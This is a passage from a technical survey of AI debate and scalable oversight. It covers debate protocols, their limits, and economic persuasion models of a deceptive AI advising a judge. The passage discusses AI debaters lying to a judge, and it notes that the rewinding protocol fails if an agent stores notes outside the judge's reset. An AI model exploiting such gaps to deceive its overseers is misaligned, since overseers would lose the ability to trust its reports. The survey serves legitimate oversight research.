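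Honest provers now face the difficulty. Suppose Alice has a true argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest Bob can say that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one step is wrong, and give each step a 1 per cent chance of being the wrong one. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice can win very little by disputing any one of them.

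Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. Compare the true answers to the subclaims with any set of random answers in which each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, we have

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The 100-step argument has ρ = 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion wrong every time. For more stable arguments, ρ is much smaller. If Bob is badly wrong about the conclusion of such an argument, he must also be noticeably wrong about some subclaim. The error can shrink by a factor of up to ρ in each round as Alice traces it from claim to subclaim, so the protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ each round.

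With *d* rounds, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does better on average by answering correctly, though a lie may still earn her more on some questions. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the theorem concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice fixes her strategy first and Bob gives his best reply.

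If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she may lose even though she's right, but debaters still gain nothing by giving false answers. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, Alice should provide enough tests to show that the code probably works even if Bob has some doubt about each one.

Two features of the proof limit what we can conclude about training. First, the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the theorem is useful only when Alice splits claims into a few parts. Second, the proof constructs Bob by a learning procedure that compares his probabilities with the true answers at every step. Nobody could run this procedure, because nobody has those answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would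 find him.

### Refusing arguments that are too sensitive

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses at once if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities explained below, and the debate continues about that one.

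In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she must be wrong about at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers.

 Bob picks one of the papers that Alice counts as supporting her, and catches a false one with probability

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

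This holds however many papers there are. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can instead point out that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

Li and colleagues extend this reasoning to other ways of combining subclaims. Call a set of subclaims a *flipping set* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of at least zero, so that the weights in every flipping set add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ:

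$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every flipping set } B$$

Bob picks each subclaim with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ, where ρ is the same as in the stability condition. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so those answers form a flipping set and have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

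If Alice counts 66 of the 99 papers and is lying, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. If she counts only 50, each paper she counts is a flipping set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If the rules set the limit at 4, Bob can accept the first argument and reject the second.

The cost follows by repeating this step. If Alice's original claim is false, the debate moves to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round. After *d* rounds it has reached a false claim that a person can judge directly with probability at least

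$$\frac{1}{\rho} \times \frac{1}{\rho} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{\rho} = \rho^{-d}$$

If the debaters repeat the whole debate *N* times, Alice escapes every time with probability at most (1 − ρ^(−*d*))^*N*, so on the order of ρ^*d* repetitions are enough to catch her reliably. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, about 300 debates are enough to catch her with 99 per cent probability. Each debate needs one human judgement, so this takes far fewer judgements than checking all 970,299 final claims in the full tree, which has 99 subclaims at each split. With ten rounds, however, ρ^*d* is over a million.

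The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for every question instead of on average, and honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the opponent does. Bob only needs to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims. He doesn't have to know which of them are false or adapt to her strategy. Understanding this dependence can still be hard, because the number of flipping sets may grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, although for a majority vote the weights are easy to find.

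Alice still has to find an argument with low sensitivity and be able to answer its subclaims. In a mathematical proof every step has to hold, so ρ equals the number of steps. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a computer to check, and use debate only for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

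### Why a black box limits every protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single team, show the team the whole tree of subclaims, and count how many times it consults the black box. Suppose it does so *m* times, and that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then there is always some set of final claims that would reverse the conclusion but that the team is unlikely to look at. If human judgement were different on exactly those claims, the correct verdict would change, but the team would notice with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases, it needs

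$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

With ρ = 4, three rounds and a 1 per cent error rate, that means at least 63 queries, while the protocol uses about 300.

The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with a single human answer, but only if the debaters worked through the whole tree.

The lower bound depends heavily on the black-box assumption. A language model has learned regularities in human judgement, and may be able to predict which papers in a field are unreliable before it checks any of them. The assumption excludes that kind of knowledge, so the bound doesn't prove that a trained Bob would need ρ^*d* attempts. Li and colleagues take this limitation as a reason to look for theories that go beyond the black box.

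The same assumption blocks the algebra behind IP = PSPACE. That proof turns a computation into polynomials. For example, if *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. These polynomials also have values at other numbers, such as *x* = 5, and the judge catches lies by testing claims at random points of this kind. At the end, the judge has to calculate the value at one such point without help. This is impossible for human judgement, because people can only answer yes or no to questions in ordinary language, and calculating the value from those answers would in general require their answers to every possible question.

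In complexity theory, a result *relativises* if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same black box. The theorem that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE relativises, but the theorem that IP = PSPACE does not.

### Proofs without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for proofs that relativise but need only one debater. They object that debate requires two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful. As the example of the altered ledger showed, a single debater can't efficiently prove every claim about a black box. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only computations that are *ε-robust*, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers never changes the result.

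The protocol separates human judgement from the rest of the computation. The debater has a list of every question the computation needs people to answer, along with the answers, and proves that the computation gives the claimed result if those answers are correct. This proof involves no black box, so the usual algebraic methods work. The judge then checks a random sample of the answers with people. If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so a sample of around 1/ε answers is likely to include a wrong one.

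The judge never reads the whole list, and later questions may depend on earlier answers. The debater could invent parts of the list to suit each question. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the debater send short checksums of the list at the start. One version of the protocol works against a cheating debater with unlimited computing power. Another needs fewer rounds and less work from the judge, but it relies on cryptography and so works only against a debater limited to polynomial time.

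A second method, for black boxes that are themselves simple polynomials, needs only one query. A database can be converted into this form, but a person's judgement can't, for the reason given above.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a handful of their answers means little. They add that developers could make a task more robust by asking several people each question. This helps with careless errors, but not with tasks in which every part has to be correct, such as the legal contract Chen and colleagues use as an example. If the contract has 1,000 passages and five people vote on each, three changed votes out of 5,000 can still reverse the result. A judge would need more than 1,000 random checks for an even chance of finding one of the changed votes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who used the contract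 example first, point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work needed for robust computations by resetting the model between questions, which can't be done with a person. A developer can save a model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask another, which the model answers with no memory of the first. The judge can therefore have the debater prepare a long proof without sending it, and rewind the debater to that point before asking for each piece. Since no answer can depend on the judge's other questions, it is as if the debater had written the whole proof down in advance.

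After reading the computation's description once, the judge does an amount of work that depends on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, but hardly at all on the size of the computation. A cheating debater succeeds with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power, and repetition can reduce this probability. The guarantee fails if the debater can remember anything across a rewind, for example by storing notes somewhere that the judge doesn't restore. This could be a serious problem for AI agents that write files or send messages.

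Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations with up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) calls to a black box, a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The judge typically made about 76 calls. At around seven million calls, checking became faster than running the computation directly, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time.

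## Debate as persuasion: cheap talk, disclosure and committed signals

The protocols described so far help a judge who has limited computing power. In the economic models, the judge instead lacks information and has to get it from debaters who want a particular decision.

The economic models share some notation. The state of the world, ω, is what the judge wants to know. The judge starts with a prior over the possible states, receives a message and takes an action *a*, such as giving a verdict. The judge's utility is *u*(*a*, ω) and the debater's is *v*(*a*, ω), and everyone knows both functions. The simplest case has one debater. It resembles *consultancy*, a comparison condition in debate experiments in which an AI argues for an assigned answer without an opponent.

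### Talk that nobody can check

Cheap talk consists of claims that nobody can check and that don't themselves change the speaker's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much such talk can convey when the debater and the judge want different things.

Suppose a share ω of the payments in a ledger is irregular, and every value of ω between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The judge names an estimate *a* and loses (*a* − ω)². Alice knows ω but wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high, so she loses (*a* − ω − 0.1)².

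Alice can't credibly report the exact share. If the judge believed her, she would add 0.1 to it. If the judge expected this and subtracted 0.1, she would add 0.2, and so on. But the judge can believe a vaguer message, such as whether the share is below or above 0.3. The judge's best estimates are then the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. When the share is exactly 0.3, Alice would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. She prefers 0.15 when the share is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so she never gains by lying. The judge's average squared error falls from about 0.083 with no message to about 0.031.

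Crawford and Sobel show that every equilibrium has this form: in effect, Alice reports only which of several intervals contains ω. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one.) In the ledger example, let *b* be Alice's bias. At the border between two intervals she must be indifferent between the two estimates, which requires the upper interval to be 4*b* wider than the lower one. So *N* intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if

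$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, and a bias of 0.1 allows up to two. With a bias of 0.25 or more, there is only one interval, so Alice's message carries no information. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel show that the judge does better when Alice's preferences are closer to the judge's, if the two play the equilibrium with the most intervals.

In a *babbling equilibrium*, messages carry no information and the judge ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one, even when Alice and the judge want exactly the same thing. Alice has no reason to choose her words carefully if the judge ignores them, and the judge is right to ignore them if they are unrelated to the truth.

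In AI debate the conflict of interest is extreme, because a debater gains from winning whatever the truth is. Suppose the ledger has either 768 or 256 irregular payments, and Alice argues for 768. If some message made the judge more likely to rule for 768, she would send it in both cases, so the verdict can't depend on the truth.

Adding Bob does not help if the judge can check nothing. Whatever rule the judge uses to turn a transcript into a verdict, Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game over that verdict. Their available messages and payoffs are the same whether the true total is 768 or 256, so Alice's chance of winning under optimal play is the same too. With equal priors, the judge is therefore right half the time. In the halving debate, almost everything Alice and Bob said was cheap talk, but the judge reached the right verdict because looking up one payment at the end made the result of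 the game depend on the truth.

Cheap talk describes a debater's freedom to claim anything well, but it leaves out penalties for lying and evidence the judge can check, such as quotations and calculations. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds a second channel to Crawford and Sobel's model, on which misreporting reduces the sender's payoff. This model is closer to a debate with penalties for false statements.

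### Evidence that a debater can hide but not forge

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) illustrates verifiable disclosure with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report them precisely, vaguely or not at all, but he can't say anything false, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. The buyer decides how much to buy, and the salesman's commission rises with the amount.

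Suppose Alice has written a program that passes 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its tests, with equal probability. She wants the judge's estimate of this number to be as high as possible. She can show the judge the test log or stay silent, but she can't alter the log.

If Alice always stayed silent, the judge would estimate 2.5 passes. She would do better to show the log if it had 3 or 4 passes. Silence would then mean 1 or 2 passes, and the judge's estimate after silence would fall to 1.5. Alice would then also show a log with 2 passes, so silence would mean 1. The judge therefore learns the number in every case. Economists call this *unravelling*.

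The argument works for any number of quality levels. Suppose Alice stays silent at several levels. The judge's estimate after silence is then an average of those levels, so the highest of them is above the estimate. At that level, Alice would gain by showing the log, so this can't be an equilibrium. She can stay silent at one level at most, and it has to be the lowest.

Milgrom's proof also covers vague reports such as "at least two". Alice can always show the exact number, so she will make a vaguer report only if it leads the judge to an estimate at least as high as the true number. The judge's estimates are therefore never too low. Since a Bayesian judge who knows her strategy makes estimates that are correct on average, they can't be too high either, and must be exactly right in every case. Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

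Babbling is harder to sustain here than in cheap talk. Milgrom's game has a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom excludes it by requiring a *sequential equilibrium*, in which the buyer must respond sensibly to any report, even one the salesman was never expected to make. For example, a judge who has seen a log with four passes can't reasonably keep estimating 2.5.

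If unravelling worked perfectly, consultancy would be enough, since a sceptical judge would learn everything from a single biased AI. But unravelling requires the judge to know that Alice has the log. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that Alice has no log half the time and can't prove that she has none, so the judge can't treat silence as proof of a bad result. The judge's estimate after silence is about 2.17, so Alice also stays silent when the software passes two tests, and unravelling stops there.

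This model suits experiments in which debaters quote from a text that the judge can't read, and software verifies the quotations. It doesn't cover reasoning, because debaters can make up bad arguments even when they can't make up quotations. It is also of little use when the judge can take in only part of the evidence. In the ledger, Alice can prove that the total is 768 rather than 256 by showing 257 irregular payments, but the judge can inspect only a few.

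### A signal chosen in advance

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let the debater commit to a rule before learning anything. The rule, called a *signal*, gives the probability of each message in each state. The judge sees the rule and then the message it produces, which the debater can't hide or change.

In their example, a prosecutor wants to convince a judge that a defendant is guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, deciding which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires a full report of the outcome. The best investigation for the prosecutor has these probabilities:

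| Defendant | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

When the result points to guilt, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The judge is now indifferent between the two verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent. The judge does this despite knowing that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

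The investigation does not make the judge any more accurate. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70 per cent of the time. With it, the judge is right about all the guilty defendants (30 per cent of the total) and four sevenths of the innocent ones (40 per cent), which also makes 70 per cent. The prosecutor raises the probability of guilt only to the point where the judge is willing to convict. At that point acquitting would be just as good, so the judge gains nothing from the result.

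The general method uses the fact that a Bayesian judge's posteriors must average out to the prior. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can result from some signal.

The prosecutor's problem can therefore be solved with a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's posterior. The payoff is 0 below one half and 1 from there on. The prosecutor can also reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph by mixing their posteriors. The line from a posterior of 0 to a posterior of one half has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, and no other line is higher there. In general, the best achievable payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff graph. The debater does best by revealing nothing if the graph is concave and everything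 if it is convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce communication, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model.

The same prosecutor gets very different results under the three sets of rules. In the disclosure case below, the prosecutor knows the truth and has proof of it.

| Rules | Defendants convicted | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
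| Cheap talk | 0% | 70% |
| Verifiable disclosure | 30% | 100% |
| Committed signal | 60% | 70% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as in any other communication game, so 60 per cent is the most the prosecutor can achieve. Commitment also removes babbling, because the chosen rule fixes what each message means.

The assumption is realistic in some settings. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. An AI model with fixed weights is also committed to a rule, in the sense that the weights determine how likely it is to give each answer in each situation. But the assumption also requires the judge to know that rule, including how often the model would make the same argument if the argument were false. The weights also keep changing during debate training.

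"Persuasion" has a narrow meaning here. Kamenica (2019) defines it as influencing behaviour by providing information, and considers only decision-makers who understand how that information was produced. This excludes flattery, confusing arguments and other tactics that rely on the judge reasoning badly.

UK AISI asks whether developers could get more information out of an AI that they know is trying to deceive them, for example by limiting the form of its messages. In the prosecutor example, the judge would always be right if the rules allowed only a complete investigation or none. The prosecutor would choose the complete one, preferring to convict 30 per cent of defendants rather than nobody.

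### What a second debater adds

In the disclosure game, a judge may not need a second debater if the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) reach this result in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, which examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant evidence. If the judge lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition is generally not enough, but it can make up for what the judge lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

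The software example shows why opposition matters. Suppose a naive judge draws no conclusion from silence and estimates 2.5 passes unless someone shows the log. Alice wants a high estimate, so on her own she will show the log only when the number is 3 or 4. A second debater who also wants a high estimate would do the same. But if Bob wants a low estimate, he will show the log when the number is 1 or 2. Whether the judge's estimate would be too high or too low, one of the two debaters gains by correcting it. The judge therefore learns the number without needing a prior or knowing what the debaters want.

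The economic models come closest to interactive proofs here. In the halving debate, too, the judge needed no prior, because one side always gained by exposing an error. Both arguments require that the debater who is right can prove it. In this example, Bob can do so by showing the judge the log. When he faces an obfuscated argument, he knows there is a mistake but can't prove it to the judge.

Milgrom and Roberts's result also suggests that if debaters have verifiable evidence and opposed interests, debate should beat consultancy by a wide margin when the judge is naive, and by much less when the judge is good at drawing inferences from what a debater leaves out. Experiments can test this prediction.

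Gentzkow and Kamenica later extended Bayesian persuasion to several senders who commit to their signals at the same time. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* explains that full revelation is always an equilibrium if there are at least two senders and each can reveal everything. If Alice and Bob both reveal everything, neither can keep anything from the judge by revealing less. But this equilibrium exists even if both would prefer to keep the judge ignorant, so its existence is weak evidence that debaters would reveal everything.

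Opposed interests can rule out the other equilibria. Suppose the prosecutor faces a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal whatever the truth is, and each side can add a further test to whatever the other reveals. The prosecutor's favourite investigation leaves the judge with a posterior probability of guilt of one half and ready to convict. The defence lawyer would then order a test that settles the question, since half of these defendants are innocent and would go free. If the posterior is between 0 and one half, the judge is about to acquit, so the prosecutor would order the test. Both sides are content to add nothing only when the judge is certain. Adding the defence lawyer therefore raises the judge's accuracy from 70 to 100 per cent.

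According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Ravindran and Cui proved in 2020 that zero-sum competition leads to full revelation in every equilibrium if the senders' payoffs are "globally nonlinear" in the judge's beliefs. To see why some such condition is necessary, suppose Alice's reward is the probability the judge finally gives her answer, and Bob's reward is the rest. Since the judge's posteriors average to the prior, Alice expects the same reward whatever either of them reveals. Neither has any reason to reveal anything, so an equilibrium exists in which the judge learns nothing. A developer might well prefer this reward to a simple win or loss because it varies smoothly with the judge's opinion, but in this model it would remove the incentive to inform the judge.

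The same reward causes no such problem in the disclosure game, where Alice and Bob already know which side the evidence favours when they decide whether to show it. One of them therefore always gains by showing it. With committed signals, they choose their signals before they know which side the evidence will favour.

For an ordinary judge, Ravindran and Cui's condition can hold only if every state calls for a different action, which is impossible when there are more states than possible verdicts. This failure is mostly harmless in a debate with two verdicts. The debaters may leave the judge unsure between two states that call for the same verdict. If one of the remaining states called for the other verdict, the debater who was about to lose would gain by revealing it.

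### Several AIs with different biases

Most AI systems that people consult are neither trying to win a debate nor perfectly aligned with the user. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* describes a user who consults several AI systems, each with its own objective. Each system's provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how the system replies at each point. The user knows these rules, holds a private conversation with each system, and then chooses an action. She may have information that the systems lack. All utilities lie between 0 and 1.

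The central condition concerns the providers' objectives taken together. If *U*ᵢ is the utility of provider *i*, there must be weights *w*ᵢ of at least zero that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,\omega) + c - u(a,\omega)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } \omega$$

In other words, some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes within ε of the user's own. For example, a doctor might consult several medical AI systems, each with a utility that rewards the patient's recovery but also the use of one company's drugs. Even large biases cancel out in the average if one company's gain is another's loss. Suitable weights must exist, but nobody needs to know them.

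The main theorem applies when a single, perfectly aligned system could teach the user her best action. In every Nash equilibrium between the providers, she then does at most 2ε worse than she would with that aligned system.

1. Take any equilibrium and imagine that one provider switches to the aligned system's conversation rule. The user learns her best action and takes it, whichever provider switched.
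2. No provider gains by switching, because the starting point is an equilibrium. So the switch can't raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities.
3. That average matches the user's utility to within ε, apart from the constant. So the switch can't raise her utility by more than 2ε.

A second theorem allows for a less rational user, who honestly reports her current estimates in each round and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. It also requires that her information and the systems' information largely overlap, so that knowing one makes the other less useful. With two possible actions and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the published bound on the number of rounds needed to bring the error in her estimates below 0.1 is about 60 trillion.

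A third theorem covers a more practical setting, in which the user tests all the systems, picks the one that serves her best and uses only that one. A provider she hasn't chosen can influence her only by offering a better system. In equilibrium she again does at most 2ε worse than with an aligned system, even if she couldn't have learned the best action from that system.

A variant of the courtroom example shows that consulting several biased sources is not enough by itself. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor gets 2 for the conviction of a guilty defendant, 1 for the conviction of an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 for the acquittal of an innocent defendant, 1 for the acquittal of a guilty one and 0 for a conviction. Their payoffs sum exactly to the judge's, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

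Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer chooses a signal that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Even after combining both signals, the judge is right only two thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. If the lawyers take each other into account, then by the theorem the judge is right every time in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, reading two separate consultancies is a poor substitute for a debate.

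*Emergent Alignment via Competition* also reports experiments on whether the condition is realistic. In one, the language model gpt-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt that represented the user's values, and then under 100 rephrased prompts that represented imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted average of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single system. When the target was people's average ratings of movies, the reduction was about 71 per cent. An unweighted average did much worse, and on the movie ratings it did worse than the best single system. In opinion polls, weighted combinations of language models matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

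These results make the condition more plausible, but they don't show that ε is small. The experiments measured average error, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states. (The third theorem needs the match only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or with an aligned system, which helps somewhat.)

Another set of experiments computed the equilibria of small games with up to six providers. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound and was usually above it, and in most cases adding a second provider improved it significantly. These were calculations from tables of utilities, so they provide no evidence about how language models would behave in conversation.

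*Emergent Alignment via Competition* presents its model as an extension of AI debate to many systems, which may share some goals, but its guarantee is trivial for the original debate game. If Alice cares only about getting a verdict of 768 and Bob only about getting 256, every weighted average of their utilities depends only on the verdict. The judge's utility depends on whether the verdict is true, so for any given verdict it is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. No weighted average can match it with an error below ε = 1/2, so the theorem guarantees only that the judge's utility is at least 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0. To use this result, a developer would have to give the debaters some stake in the right answer as well as in winning. For debaters who care only about winning, the argument about the prosecutor and the defence lawyer is more useful, though it assumes that either side can settle the question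 with a further test.

All these results for committed signals also assume that the judge draws correct conclusions from everything the systems reveal, and that the systems reach an equilibrium. Hossain and colleagues proved in 2024 that computing such an equilibrium and computing the judge's best response are both hard in the worst case. Commitment is a reasonable assumption for models with fixed weights and little memory between sessions, but it may become less realistic for agents that remember and adapt, because they can change how they behave after the user has learned to read them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* suggests that cheap talk, where babbling is always an equilibrium, may then be the more relevant model.

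## What counts as evidence

How much the judge can learn from a message depends on whether the judge lacks computing time, as in an interactive proof, or facts, as in a persuasion game. The same message can therefore settle a dispute in one model and be worthless in the other.

### Three kinds of message

A *derivable claim*, such as 1,591 = 43 × 37, follows from what the judge already has, so the judge could confirm it with enough computing time. A *verifiable fact* is one the judge could not work out but can confirm once a debater shows it, such as an entry in a ledger that only the debaters hold. A *bare assertion* is a statement the judge can neither work out nor confirm, such as a debater's report of how a coin landed when nobody else can look at it.

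The kind of evidence a statement provides depends on the judge's situation as well as on its wording. If the judge has a copy of the ledger but no time to read it, "768 payments are irregular" is a derivable claim. If only the debaters have the ledger, the judge can confirm the total only by seeing enough entries. If the debaters can't show any entries, the total is a bare assertion.

| Message | Interactive proof | Disclosure game | Cheap-talk game |
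|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable claim | Saves the judge computing time | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| Verifiable fact | Settles the last step of a dispute | Changes the judge's beliefs | Not available |
| Bare assertion | Commits a debater to a position that the opponent can attack | Not allowed | Informative only if the debater's and the judge's interests partly coincide |

In Bayesian persuasion, the rules guarantee that the judge sees the true result of the signal, so the result counts as a verifiable fact.

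### Why a proof tells an ideal Bayesian nothing

In the economic models, derivable claims add nothing because the judge already knows them. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) states it generally: an agent who knows something also knows all its consequences. For a Bayesian judge, the problem follows from premises set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*.

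1. The judge divides a total probability of 1 among a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true.
2. The probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true.
3. A logical truth is true in every possibility, so its probability is 1. And if A implies B, then B is true in every possibility where A is true, so a judge who is certain of A is also certain of B.
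4. When the judge learns something, every possibility that conflicts with it drops to zero, and the others grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again.
5. A proof shows only that its conclusion follows from what the judge already accepts. It conflicts with none of the remaining possibilities, so no probability changes.

In symbols, if *T* is what the proof establishes, then *P*(*T*) = 1, and for any hypothesis *H*

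$$P(H \mid T) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } T)}{P(T)} = P(H)$$

Only one total is consistent with the entries in the ledger, and the model doesn't include the effort of counting them, so a Bayesian judge with a copy of the ledger would know the total before the debate began.

Real reasoners do learn from derivations. In 1915, Einstein worked out that his new theory of general relativity implied a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, even though he had made no new observation and so, by the rules above, his confidence shouldn't have changed.

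*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes an example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that is closer to debate. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few could name the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers have the same content, so a Bayesian either knows both or knows neither. A judge with limited computing power can check some answers that they couldn't find, so a debater can help by supplying them.

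### Judges who have not thought everything through

The usual argument for the first two premises is about betting. Suppose someone is 75 per cent confident in a claim and 30 per cent confident in its negation. She should be willing to pay 75 dollars for a bet that pays 100 if the claim is true, and 30 dollars for a bet that pays 100 if it is false. If she buys both, she pays 105 dollars and gets 100 back whether or not the claim is true. Anyone who is less than certain of a logical truth can also be sold bets that guarantee a loss.

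Some Bayesians accept the conclusion and treat logical omniscience as an ideal that people should approach but can't reach. This may be a reasonable view of rationality, but it doesn't help us model a judge who benefits from arguments. Another proposal lets the judge have no opinion about some logical truths. That doesn't help either, because a judge often starts a debate with an opinion, such as that both answers are equally likely.

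In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested a more useful change, which *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops. The betting argument guarantees a loss only across the logically possible worlds. Hacking and Pettigrew replace these with the worlds that a particular person has not yet ruled out, by observation or by reasoning. A student filling in a four-row truth table may reasonably become more confident in a formula as each row comes out true. The judge with the unread ledger can regard both 768 and 256 as possible, and a proof rules out worlds just as an observation does. Pettigrew still requires an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and memory to be logically omniscient.

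In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci objects that this approach becomes empty if it drops the demand for certainty about all logical truths. For example, if the woman who paid 105 dollars has not ruled out that a claim and its negation are both true, she might get 200 dollars back, so her odds no longer break any rule. Dogramaci instead proposes dynamic norms for reasoning. A model of a debate judge needs some restriction of this kind, because debaters cannot predict a judge who can believe anything.

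*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers a different restriction, which counts only guaranteed losses that depend on quick computations. *Logical Induction* (2016) models a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. The judge may then be unsure about a long calculation but not about a short one, much like the judge in an interactive proof.

We can also start from what the judge can compute. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four approaches, one of which says roughly that an agent knows a claim if her own algorithm answers "yes" when asked about it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* likewise suggests that knowing how to answer a family of questions in a reasonable time is more basic than knowing single facts. A polynomial-time judge can keep combining such abilities under suitable rules without becoming omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham found a short list of basic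 functions, and rules for combining them, that yield exactly the functions computable in polynomial time.

This account describes the judge in an interactive proof well, but it covers only which claims the judge can confirm, not how confident the judge should be about the others. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) calls earlier resource-bounded models somewhat ad hoc and names a complete decision theory with computational costs as the larger goal.

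### Choosing which facts to show

Bayesian models can also take account of computing costs on the debater's side. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studies a sender who has a list of true facts and wants the judge's belief in some claim *E* to reach a threshold *p*. Each fact rules out some possible worlds. The sender needs a selection *R* of the facts such that

$$P(E \mid R) \ge p$$

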